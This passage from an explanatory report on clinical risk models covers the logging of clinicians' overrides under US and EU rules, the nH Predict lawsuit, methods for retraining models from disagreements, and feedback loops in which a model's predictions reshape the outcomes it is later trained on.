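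The larger gap is that the duty to export feedback covers only "evidence-based" interventions, such as a reminder based on a published guideline. It excludes "predictive" interventions, which federal regulations define as tools that derive relationships from training data. If an American clinic adopted the original eFI, a frailty score that weights all deficits equally, its software might well count as evidence-based. The eFI2 would almost certainly count as predictive because its developers fitted its weights to patient data, so the duty would not apply to it.

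Developers of predictive tools have other duties. They must describe the tool's purpose, training data and validation, including how they monitor its accuracy over time, and they must manage risks to safety and fairness. They could do all of this without collecting any data on overrides.

The US health department's technology office, ASTP/ONC, has proposed cutting back the criterion. According to *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the proposal would remove the "model card" descriptions of AI tools and the related requirements on sources and risk management. Those requirements are in different paragraphs from the feedback requirement, so removing them would not in itself end the export of feedback on evidence-based tools. However, predictive tools would have much less documentation and would still have no feedback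 requirement.

ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) lists HTI-5 as a proposed rule. The office published it on 29 December 2025 and accepted comments until 27 February 2026. The proposal does not change developers' duties unless a final rule takes effect.

The EU's AI Act instead requires logs for high-risk systems whether or not they are predictive. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly so that developers can monitor them in use. Both the developer and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act also requires that human overseers be able to disregard or override the output, but it does not list a clinician's reason or estimate among the things to log. It specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems.

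Mrs Harding's outcome is not known for a year, so a practice that deleted its logs after six months, the earliest date permitted, would lose her score before it could check the prediction. Other laws on medical records may require longer storage.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage of patients and risk assessment for health insurance. The later date applies to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, which in the Act as first adopted included many medical devices.

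### Pressure not to override: the nH Predict case

Even a complete record of overrides will mislead if staff are afraid to disagree with the model. This possibility is central to an American lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth, which developed nH Predict. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs were members of Medicare Advantage plans (private insurance that provides Medicare benefits) or represent the estates of members who have died.

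The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), a prominent critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

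The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying. According to the complaint, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. The plaintiffs also allege that managers set a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the days the model projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from its projections. The complaint cites reporting by the health news site STAT for the target, and Potter writes that the target appeared in naviHealth's internal documents for 2023.

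For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to every patient, staff would have had almost no room for judgement. If it applied to the average across many patients, they could have kept one patient longer if another left early. Either way, a log from such a workplace would show close agreement between staff and model, but this would be poor evidence that the projections were right.

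The complaint also says that the model has a "90% error rate", which the plaintiffs base on their belief that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. Patients who appeal may have unusually strong cases, so this figure is another example of selective labels. Potter reports that across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval and won more than 80% of those appeals. For every 1,000 such denials, about 100 were reversed and 880 were never reconsidered. The true share of wrong denials could be from about 10% to well over 80%. None of these figures measures how accurately nH Predict estimates a length of stay.

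The complaint's claim that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal is even weaker, because it comes from a report on plans sold through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance.

The company denies the central allegation. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers describe nH Predict as a tool for planning care. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. If they are unsure whether the insurance covers a stay, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians. The lawyers say only these physicians deny coverage, after reviewing each patient individually and without relying on nH Predict. Humana, another insurer, faces a similar suit, and its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) also denies using the tool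 to refuse coverage.

Even by UnitedHealth's account, the model has some influence. Coordinators use it to help choose when to review whether a patient should stay, although the lawyers say coordinators make the final choice of date using their clinical judgement. A short projection could therefore lead to an earlier review, which would give the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying. To measure that influence, a researcher would need the projected stay, the review date the coordinator chose, the physician's decision and any performance target in force at the time. A count of how often physicians consulted the model would leave out its effect on coordinators' choice of review dates.

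The court has not yet decided who is right. In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled that federal Medicare law barred most of the claims, but he allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The main question is now whether the company kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make its decisions.

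The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) required the company to produce documents on performance evaluation, pay and discipline for the coordinators and physicians who recommend care after a hospital stay. The company had argued that records of employees' pay and discipline were irrelevant. The court refused to order disciplinary records for every naviHealth employee. The company must also produce documents on whether its developers designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, but not the source code or the data. The court expressly left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

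The same order cites a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth's staff took over the reviews when the tool was introduced, so the increase alone doesn't show whether the tool or the change in staff caused it.

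On 1 September 2026, a magistrate judge allowed the company to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court had not yet ruled on whether the case could proceed as a class action, whether nH Predict had replaced physicians' decisions, or whether managers had punished staff for departing from its projections.

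## How can disagreements be used to retrain a model?

Many disagreements need a simpler fix than retraining, and some need no change to the model. For example, Mrs Harding's practice might review a year of records like hers.

| What the practice finds | Repair |
|---|---|
| GPs keep deleting codes for problems that cleared up long ago | Correct the data |
| GPs often mention that a patient's carer is ill, which the model doesn't know | Add a predictor |
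| Some patients counted as "not admitted" were in a hospital in the next county | Relabel those outcomes |
| GPs find the risks too high, and fewer patients went into hospital than the model predicted | Recalibrate |
| GPs accept the risks but can't review so many patients | Move the threshold |
| GPs' worry predicts admissions even when they can't say what is wrong | Use their concern as an input |
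| GPs regularly choose a different treatment from the one the software recommends | Learn from their choices |

Davis, Walsh and Matheny write in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) that fixing a technical error sometimes restores a model's performance, while subtler changes in patients or practice require recalibration, retraining or revision. They add that clinicians may notice a failing tool before any monitoring system does. A sudden run of overrides is therefore a good reason to check the data before refitting the model.

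### Correcting the data and adding a predictor

Removing Mrs Harding's three old codes changes her category from severe to moderate frailty without any change to the eFI. The software bugs in the MedAware study also needed to be fixed directly, because retraining a model would not have been a sensible way to correct a wrong dosage unit.

When an override reveals a fault in a patient's record, the practice should correct every record with the same fault, including those that no GP has questioned. GPs who review only flagged patients will find errors that raised scores and miss errors that lowered them. If staff then correct records only after an override, the practice's scores will drift downwards.

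Cleaning the data can also make refitting necessary. A model fitted to records full of out-of-date dizziness codes will give dizziness little weight. Once staff remove those codes, the remaining ones belong to people who are dizzy now, and the model will underestimate their risk until someone refits it.

When clinicians keep mentioning the same fact, the model is probably missing a predictor. Singh and colleagues would class such disagreements as context overrides. In Oregon, age and the number of medicines are obvious candidates to add, because they influenced clinicians' adjustments but were not among the algorithm's listed inputs. The Oregon researchers did not test a score that included them, so their study can't show how much of the clinicians' improvement a better model would have achieved alone.

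To add a new fact to the model, such as whether a patient's carer is unwell, the practice would have to record it for every patient. If it appears only in GPs' override comments, the data will mostly cover patients whom a GP was already worried about. A blank entry could mean that the carer is well, that the patient has no carer or that nobody asked.

### Relabelling outcomes without copying the clinicians

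Relabelling makes sense when a review shows that the recorded outcome was wrong. In the Yale dementia study, relabelling the 49 patients whose dementia the codes had missed would give the next model better examples. But the algorithm had flagged only eight of them, so a hospital that reviewed only flagged patients would have left the other 41 labelled as not having dementia. Reviewers need to read a random sample of unflagged records too, as the Yale experts did.

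Using the override itself as the label is much riskier. A GP who rejects a flag is predicting that the patient will be all right, and the prediction may be wrong. Suppose a developer used the GPs' answers to relabel the 3,968 flagged patients in the Wolverhampton data, which cover all ages, with "Concern" meaning an event within 30 days and "No concern" meaning no event. Of the 518 "Concern" patients, 431 had no event, and 182 of the "No concern" patients did have one. The relabelling would therefore replace 613 correct labels with wrong ones and keep only 87 of the 269 real events.

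A model fitted to those labels would estimate how likely a GP is to be concerned about a patient, whereas the original model was meant to estimate how likely the patient is to have an event. If the developer also tested the new model against the GPs' answers, it could appear to perform very well while missing two-thirds of the events among flagged patients.

Training a model to imitate clinicians is easier to defend when no later event can show whether they were right, which is why the SURGE-Ahead researchers trained their discharge model on geriatricians' recommendations. A model that predicts emergency admission or death should instead learn from what happened to the patients, because that eventually becomes known.

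### Recalibrating, or moving the threshold

Recalibration is appropriate when the predicted risks are too high or too low across a group of patients. In the earlier example, a model gave 200 flagged patients an average risk of 45%, but only 30% went into hospital. The simplest correction multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same number. Multiplying by about 0.52 turns a prediction of 45% into 30% and one of 60% into 44%.

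Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't help a GP who thinks the model has ranked the wrong person higher. The correction also has to be based on outcomes, since clinicians may complain that the risks are too high because their own estimates are too low.

If GPs accept the predicted risks but object to the number of flags, the practice can raise the threshold. In the four-band example, flagging only the highest band would cut the list from 200 patients to 100, but it would also drop 20 of the 60 listed patients who are later admitted. Retraining the model would not show whether that is worthwhile, because the answer depends on what a review costs and achieves.

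A model can appear to be failing when the group of patients it scores has changed. Vanderbilt uses a model, not specific to older patients, that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. Davis and colleagues report that in its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one with the outcome. From February 2021, when the hospital began using the model on a much broader group of patients, the median was 136. Among the kind of patients it had covered before, the median was 22. Clinicians in the newly added clinics would have had good reason to reject most flags, but the model's performance had hardly changed for the patients it was originally used on.

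A practice may not be able to recalibrate or retrain a model locally. The licence for a commercial model can forbid it, and a small practice may have too few patient outcomes to do it reliably.

### Using clinicians' concern as an input

A developer can use a clinician's risk estimate as a predictor without treating it as the right answer. The GP's estimate of 20% for Mrs Harding would go into the new model alongside her age and diagnoses, while actual admissions would remain the outcome. Fitting the model then shows how much weight to give GPs' estimates. If they don't help predict admissions beyond what is in the record, their weight will be close to zero when the dataset is large enough.

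Adding a clinician's rating to the model's inputs suits cases where the clinician notices something that is hard to code, such as a patient who looks grey. The nurses in the Dutch emergency study clearly had information of this kind, since their first impressions helped to predict deaths. But asking for a rating takes time, and the model also needs ratings for patients the clinician isn't worried about.

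CONCERN, an early warning system in American hospitals, avoids the extra questions by looking at how nurses chart their work. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a worrying value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which explains the system's rationale, notes that electronic records have no equally visible signal and that colleagues rarely look at the concerns nurses type into them.

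A worried nurse also tends to check a patient more often. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, list inputs that capture this, including how often nurses record vital signs, comment on them and write notes, what the notes contain, and whether nurses give "as needed" medicines or withhold scheduled ones. The timing of a check matters too. A blood pressure check at 3 a.m. on an ordinary ward suggests that someone thought it worth waking the patient, whatever the reading was.

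The researchers combined 12 hours of this information in a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. They chose this model partly because clinicians wanted to understand the score. The outcomes were death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, unplanned transfer to intensive care and a call to the hospital's rapid response team. A column in the patient list shows red for the 2–3% of patients at highest risk, yellow for another 20–25% and green for the rest. In earlier tests on past records, CONCERN performed about as well as a widely used score based on the vital signs themselves and detected deterioration 42 hours earlier.

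The team then ran a year-long trial in two health systems, with four hospitals in the original plan. They randomly assigned whole wards to show the score or not, to limit how many staff worked under both arrangements. They enrolled adults of all ages, excluding hospice and palliative care patients, and planned to revise the model between phases of the trial.

According to NEJM Journal Watch, 74 wards took part, and 0.55% of patients died in hospital on wards with the CONCERN score, compared with 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) gives adjusted results for 60,893 hospital stays, 33,024 of them on wards with the score. The hazard ratios, which compare the risk at any given moment on wards with the score to the risk on other wards, were 0.64 for death, 0.93 for sepsis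 and 1.25 for unplanned transfer to intensive care.

The effect on length of stay was smaller than first reported. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reported a reduction of more than half a day, but the trial team has since issued a correction. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected ratio as 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 0.99), which would shorten the six-day average stay assumed in the protocol by about six hours.

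The rise in intensive care transfers may reflect staff moving patients earlier, which would fit with the fall in deaths. Yin and colleagues caution against treating every transfer as a harm.

The CONCERN trial is unusually strong evidence that a score built on clinicians' behaviour can help patients. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' concern, because the comparison wards had usual care rather than an equally prominent score based on vital signs. Other trials of predictive surveillance have been less encouraging. Yin and colleagues pooled the trials that met their stricter criteria, which excluded CONCERN, and found an odds ratio for death of 1.22, with very wide uncertainty (0.61 to 2.31). The CONCERN result needs repeating, ideally with older patients analysed separately.

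Other hospitals may also find the inputs hard to reproduce. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher who was not one of the trial's authors, points out that charting habits vary between hospitals, wards and even nurses on the same ward. On a busy shift, a nurse may check a patient promptly but enter the results hours later. A GP practice has no equivalent of hourly nursing records, so Mrs Harding's GP would probably have to enter an estimate directly.

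### Learning from decisions that clinicians agree on

Sometimes the recorded outcome is accurate but captures only part of what a service cares about. A practice choosing patients for a care manager might train a model on hospital admissions, but some patients who are never admitted need a lot of help. Clinicians' past decisions could help identify needs that admissions don't capture.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose using those decisions only where experts are consistent. The difficulty is that usually only one clinician has assessed each patient, so nobody can simply count how many agree. The method gets round this in four steps:

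1. Train a model to predict what the clinician decided, using the information in the record.
2. Pick out the cases where this model is very sure of the decision, for example at least 95% sure.
3. Estimate how each prediction would change if one clinician's cases counted slightly more. Drop cases where the prediction depends heavily on one or a few clinicians.
4. In the remaining cases, use the clinician's decision as the label. Everywhere else, use the recorded outcome. Train the final model on this mixture.

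The third step matters because clinicians don't see random patients. If one GP looks after everyone in a nursing home and never refers any of them to a falls clinic, a model could predict those decisions almost perfectly, which would show only that this GP is consistent.

The researchers tested the method on real emergency patients' vital signs with 20 simulated triage experts. They defined the patients who needed priority as those who would be admitted, were in severe pain or were over 65, but the recorded outcome was only admission. A model trained on admissions had an AUC of about 0.80 for finding patients who needed priority. Models trained only on the experts' decisions had AUCs from 0.43 to 0.55, because the simulated experts made many mistakes about younger patients without pain. Training on the mixed labels gave an AUC of about 0.86.

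The method extracted useful knowledge from experts whose decisions would have made poor labels overall. But the researchers had built that knowledge into the simulation by making the experts very good at assessing older patients and those in pain. The method assumes that consistent decisions are usually correct, which past decisions alone cannot confirm. When every simulated expert turned away all women, for example, the AUC fell to 0.60.

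The real-world test used 46,544 calls to a Pennsylvania county's child-abuse hotline, made before the county introduced a risk model. The recorded outcome was whether the child was removed from home within two years. The mixed labels helped the model find more cases where investigators confirmed the allegation or offered the family services, with little loss in predicting removal. A model trained only on call workers' decisions was much worse at predicting removal. These results are encouraging, but they come from a very different field, and the comparison covers only calls that staff chose to investigate.

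If a GP's decision about an older patient depends on something outside the record, such as a recent bereavement, the first model will rarely predict that decision with 95% confidence, so the case will keep its recorded outcome. The method can learn a rule that GPs share, such as always offering help to patients with advanced dementia, but it will miss most of what a GP knows about one particular patient.

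It also works best on decisions that clinicians made before they saw any score. Clinicians who have seen a score may agree with one another only because they all accepted the same model's advice.

### Learning from the overrides themselves

Singh and colleagues treat each override as a preference for one action over another. If software recommends a heart failure drug and the clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead, the clinician appears to prefer referral. The method learns which action is best from many such choices. A practice that only wants to predict admissions doesn't need this method, because it has no actions to compare.

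The method assumes that each action has a value that nobody observes directly. The probability that a clinician prefers their own choice, *a′*, to the recommendation, *r*, is:

P(*a′* preferred to *r*) = σ(β(κ) × [R(*s*, *a′*, *c*) − R(*s*, *r*, *c*)])

R is the value of an action for a patient in state *s* and a setting *c*, which includes how the clinic is paid. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The clinician's capability in that area of medicine, κ, runs from 0 to 1, and it determines how strongly their choices reflect the difference in value:

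β(κ) = β0 + β1κ

Both β0 and β1 are positive, so the choice of a more capable clinician, one with a higher κ, is better evidence of which action is best. Suppose one action is better than another by 1 unit, with β0 = 0.5 and β1 = 2. A clinician with κ = 0.9 has a β of 2.3 and would choose the better action 91% of the time. One with κ = 0.2 has a β of 0.9 and would choose it 71% of the time.

Including payment in the value is questionable. Singh and colleagues include it because they think the right action depends partly on the contract a clinic works under. But a patient's need for a drug doesn't change with the contract, and a model that learns value this way may recommend actions because they pay well.

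The software has to estimate both the value of each action and the capability of each clinician, so it alternates between them:

1. Begin with recommendations from clinical guidelines, and rough estimates of capability from each clinician's training and experience.
2. Hold the values fixed. Give clinicians a higher κ if the current values predict their decisions well, and a lower one if they don't.
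3. Hold the capabilities fixed. Re-estimate the values, weighting each decision by β(κ).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The type of override also affects its weight. A genuine difference of judgement counts in full towards the values, a suspected lack of capability counts for less, and an override caused by lack of time does not count. A third model infers the type of each override, and it depends on the other two models. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the three together will converge.

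### Suppression bias and a weighted vote

The weights are meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, the loss of correct but difficult advice because many clinicians lack the skill or confidence to follow it.

A simplified vote shows how large the weights must be. Of 50 clinicians, 35 have κ = 0.2 and override the recommendation, while 15 have κ = 0.9 and accept it. With equal weights, the overrides win by 35 to 15. With capability weights, the totals are:

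- overrides: 35 × (β0 + 0.2β1) = 35β0 + 7β1
- acceptances: 15 × (β0 + 0.9β1) = 15β0 + 13.5β1

The acceptances outweigh the overrides only if 6.5β1 is greater than 20β0, so β1/β0 must exceed about 3.1. At a ratio of 3, the overrides still outweigh the acceptances, by 56 to 55.5 (in units of β0). At a ratio of 4, the acceptances outweigh the overrides by 69 to 63. Singh and colleagues don't recommend a ratio, so using their formula does not in itself prevent suppression bias. No ratio would be high enough if the software rated the capability of the 15 accepting clinicians below about 0.47.

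The preference formula also fits this situation badly. Because β is always positive, the formula implies that even the least capable clinician will choose the better action more than half the time. But in one of the paper's examples, 80% of early-career nurse practitioners reject a recommendation that is usually correct, which no value of κ between 0 and 1 can produce. The weights make these rejections count for less, but each one still counts as evidence against the drug. A separate term for how hard an action is to carry out would describe the problem better.

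### Who decides which clinicians are capable?

The current model's ratings of clinicians help to train the next version, so retraining can reinforce an early mistake. Suppose all clinicians start with equal weight, and the 35 overrides lead the model to rate referral as better than the drug. The model then predicts those 35 clinicians' decisions well and the other 15's badly. In the next round it rates the 35 as more capable and gives them more weight, which increases its confidence that referral is better.

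Starting from clinical guidelines makes this mistake less likely but could cause a different one. A geriatrician might often decline guideline treatments for very frail patients because the side effects would outweigh the benefits. A model that started from the guidelines would predict those decisions poorly and could rate the geriatrician as less capable than a colleague who prescribes the drugs to everyone. Singh and colleagues also say that the system should weight all overrides equally for its first four to eight weeks, so the first mistake could still happen.

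The method can distinguish poor advice from low clinician capability only if clinicians differ in capability. In the paper's illustration, experienced doctors override a recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career nurse practitioners 80%. Singh and colleagues take the 15% as the best guide to how often the advice is wrong. That is plausible, but it assumes the experienced doctors are right, and they could share a bias. A small practice with three similar GPs might have no such pattern to learn from.

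Singh and colleagues propose breaking the circle by checking the trained model against the outcomes of patients whose data were not used in training. If the actions it rates highest are associated with worse outcomes, developers should reject the model and start again, relying more heavily on their initial estimates of capability. Singh and colleagues leave outcomes out of training to keep them as an independent check.

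The check is only as reliable as the comparison between patients. Clinicians may refer sicker patients to a cardiologist, and those patients may do worse whatever the cardiologist does. A naive comparison would then make referral look harmful. Singh and colleagues accept that developers would need statistical methods that separate the effect of a treatment from differences between patients, but they don't work these out. They also note that insurance claims and health records capture hospital admissions and deaths much better than loss of function or quality of life. Still being able to cook and wash may matter as much to someone like Mrs Harding as staying out of hospital.

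Singh and colleagues, who work for a company that deploys such a system, have only proposed this method. They report no empirical validation, though they say some is under way. For services that cannot build the whole method, they suggest a simpler version that weights overrides by clinicians' experience or past performance and monitors whether the software's advice drifts towards easier treatments.

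## How can retraining reinforce the model's own errors?

Even a model trained on patients' real outcomes can learn its own errors, because doctors' responses to its scores affect those outcomes. A wrong prediction of death can lead doctors to withhold treatment, and if the patient then dies, the prediction appears correct in the record. A correct warning can lead to care that prevents the harm, so the warning looks like a false alarm, as Mrs Harding's did when a medication review prevented her fall.

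Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a hospital example of each loop. A forecast of death is self-confirming if doctors stop life-saving treatment because of it. A warning of readmission is self-defeating if it leads to a follow-up visit that prevents the readmission. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call the first a positive feedback loop, even though it can cause deaths, and the second a negative feedback loop.

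### Both loops in the same 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 older inpatients, 100 of whom would die with its usual care. A model flags 200 of the 1,000, including 60 of those who would die. Assume the flags make no difference to the other 800 patients, so 40 of them still die.

In the self-confirming loop, doctors take a flag to mean that more treatment is pointless, and they move a random half of the flagged patients to comfort care. Patients who would have died anyway still die. Of those who would have survived with full treatment, 40% die without it. Doctors move 70 of the 140 false alarms to comfort care, so 28 people die because of the flag.

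In the self-defeating loop, doctors give flagged patients more care. The extra care prevents half of the 60 deaths and harms nobody.

| | Usual care | Self-confirming loop | Self-defeating loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 200 flagged | 60 | 88 | 30 |
| All deaths | 100 | 128 | 70 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 44% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 69% | 43% |
| Specificity | 84% | 87% | 82% |
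| AUC | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

All three columns use the same model, yet every measure of its accuracy improves when 28 more patients die and worsens when 30 are saved.

When the hospital retrains the model in the self-confirming loop, the new version predicts a 44% risk of death for patients like the flagged ones, although their risk with usual care is 30%. If doctors keep moving half of them to comfort care, the prediction stays at 44%. If doctors respond to the higher risk by moving three-quarters of them, 102 of the 200 die, and the next version predicts a 51% risk. The loop escalates only if doctors respond more strongly to the higher scores or the new model flags more people.

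In the self-defeating loop, the new version predicts a 15% risk. If the hospital gives extra care only to patients with a predicted risk above 20%, these patients stop getting it, and the death rate returns to 60 in every 200. A third version, trained on those deaths, would flag patients like these again.

Predictions can also settle between the two extremes. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The score could settle at 30%, where clinicians give a moderate amount of treatment and so keep the risk at 30%. The score would be accurate, but the patient would get less treatment than an untreated risk of 50% warrants.

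*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes self-confirming predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. In the example, 30 of the patients moved to comfort care would have died anyway. Nobody looking at the records could tell them apart from the 28 whom full treatment would have saved.

### When false alarms turn into deaths

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the self-confirming loop using 31,269 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The patients were not specifically older people, and about 10% died. The simulation works like this:

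1. Train a model to predict death. Set its threshold to give a chosen false positive rate, which is the share of survivors it flags (the opposite of specificity). The main experiments used 20%.
2. Apply the model to a new batch of patients.
3. Whenever it predicts death for a patient who survived, toss a weighted coin that represents the doctor's trust in the model. If the doctor trusts it, change the patient's label from "survived" to "died".
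4. Update the model with the altered labels, reset the threshold to get back to 20%, and repeat.

The researchers tested each version on separate patients with unaltered labels. With logistic regression, the AUC stayed stable while the false positive rate kept rising.

In a simplified example, 900 of 1,000 patients survive and the model flags 180 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. If doctors trust every flag, the new data contain only 720 survivors. To reach a 20% rate in those data, the team lowers the threshold for flagging until the model flags 144 of the 720. But the model still flags patients like the original 180, so the real rate is 324 out of 900, or 36%. The AUC stays the same because the ranking has not changed, and the team believes that the false positive rate is still 20%. Keeping the original training data in the calculation slows the increase but does not stop it.

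In one experiment, Adam and colleagues updated random forests (models that combine many decision trees) every year, and the loop lowered their AUC below that of a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated. Without the loop, the regularly updated models clearly outperformed the old one. A hospital that doesn't know how strong its loop is therefore can't tell whether updating will help.

The false positive rate also depended on how the model was updated. It rose fastest when each update made one small adjustment using only the latest batch. Refitting the model on the past year's data was also among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a new records system. Methods that kept the original training data did best, since the model had not yet influenced the labels in that data.

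The false positive rate rose less when simulated doctors trusted 50% to 90% of the model's predictions than when they trusted all of them. The researchers also tried reducing the doctors' trust as the model's false positive rate rose. This worked for XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, but not for random forests. The simulation measured the rate on the original training data, where the random forest seemed to be improving, so the doctors' trust increased.

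The label-changing rule assumes a very strong effect. With a false positive rate of 20% and complete trust, it adds 180 deaths per 1,000 patients to the 100 real ones. Mortality would rise from 10% to 28%, which a hospital would almost certainly notice. In the comfort-care example above, 28 of the 140 false alarms ended in death, which is already a lot. The rule also assumes that false reassurance never matters, because patients who die would have died with any treatment.

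Adam and colleagues call their study a "worst-case analysis". It is good evidence that a feedback loop can increase false alarms while the AUC still looks good, but it is a poor guide to how quickly this would happen in a real hospital.

### When successful warnings look like mistakes

In the preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues mainly simulated the self-defeating loop and made milder assumptions. The final version, summarised in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), used 130,000 critical care admissions. These patients were not specifically older people either.

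To test retraining, Vaid and colleagues split records from the same Boston hospital into ten periods. They trained a model on one period to predict death, simulated its use in the next, retrained it and repeated the process for later periods. After each update, they set the threshold to catch 90% of deaths. In the simulation, doctors prevented the death after some of the model's correct warnings, which changed those patients' labels from "died" to "survived". The lowest rate they tried was 5% of correct warnings.

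After one retraining at that rate, the model had an AUC of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.27, compared with 0.82 and 0.44 if there had been no intervention. Among 900 survivors, the lower specificity would raise the number of false alarms from 504 to 657. The retrained model also tended to underestimate risk, as expected when some of the most dangerous cases are labeled "survived".

The 39% relative drop in specificity is at the top of the range in the published paper, which reports losses of 9% to 39% after one retraining. The preprint's averages also suggest that this round was unusually bad. Across all retrainings, average specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at the 5% rate, a relative loss of 20%. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds.

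Successful prevention can't explain all of the results, because Vaid and colleagues also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients whom the model rated as safe. They changed 1% of those patients' labels from "survived" to "died". In a group of 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, prevention would change four or five labels, which is 5% of the 90 correct warnings. With a specificity of 0.44, the model would correctly rate 396 patients as safe, and neglect would change about four of their labels, nearly as many as prevention. Neglect might also reduce specificity more, because a model would have to flag many more people who look healthy to keep catching 90% of deaths.

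A model can also distort the data used to train another model. In a second test, Vaid and colleagues simulated a New York hospital system that used one model to predict acute kidney injury and then built another to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours, so preventing the injury could also prevent the death. When 5% of correct warnings of kidney injury prevented it, the data lost 18 deaths. When half did, the data lost 185.

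The AUC of the new mortality model fell only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst, but its specificity fell by 8% to 15%, according to both the preprint and the published paper. The same thing could happen in geriatric care if a falls score led to fewer hip fractures. A hospital that later built its first model to predict death or care home admission would be training it on data that the falls score had already changed.

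Two models in use at once can interfere with each other even without retraining. If Mrs Harding's GP stops a sedative because of a falls score, the admission score calculated that morning is out of date. In the published simulation, two models reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The effect was small when doctors acted on few predictions.

### How an accurate model can do harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can remain accurate in use and still be harmful.

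In one example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It uses tumour growth rate to predict who will live for six months, then treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. Unfortunately, the fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

Suppose 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours live at least six months, with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 live that long with radiotherapy and 30 without it. A policy of withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours would cause 20 more deaths within six months. The model's AUC would rise from 0.60 to 0.70, because the gap in survival between the two groups would widen. If the hospital then retrained the model, predicted survival for fast-growing tumours would drop from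 50% to 30%, and the policy would look even more sensible.

The proof covers a simple situation. The model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, and the mix of patients stays the same. Doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and they now treat only patients whose prediction is above a threshold. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for those with a good outlook, the AUC will stay the same or rise, however accurate the model was at the start.

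A rising AUC can also be good news, however. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, giving an effective treatment to patients with a good outlook would also raise the AUC, because those patients would do better. If a service starts its first falls programme and gives it to the highest-risk patients, a falling AUC is a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital might withdraw a useful model because its accuracy had dropped.

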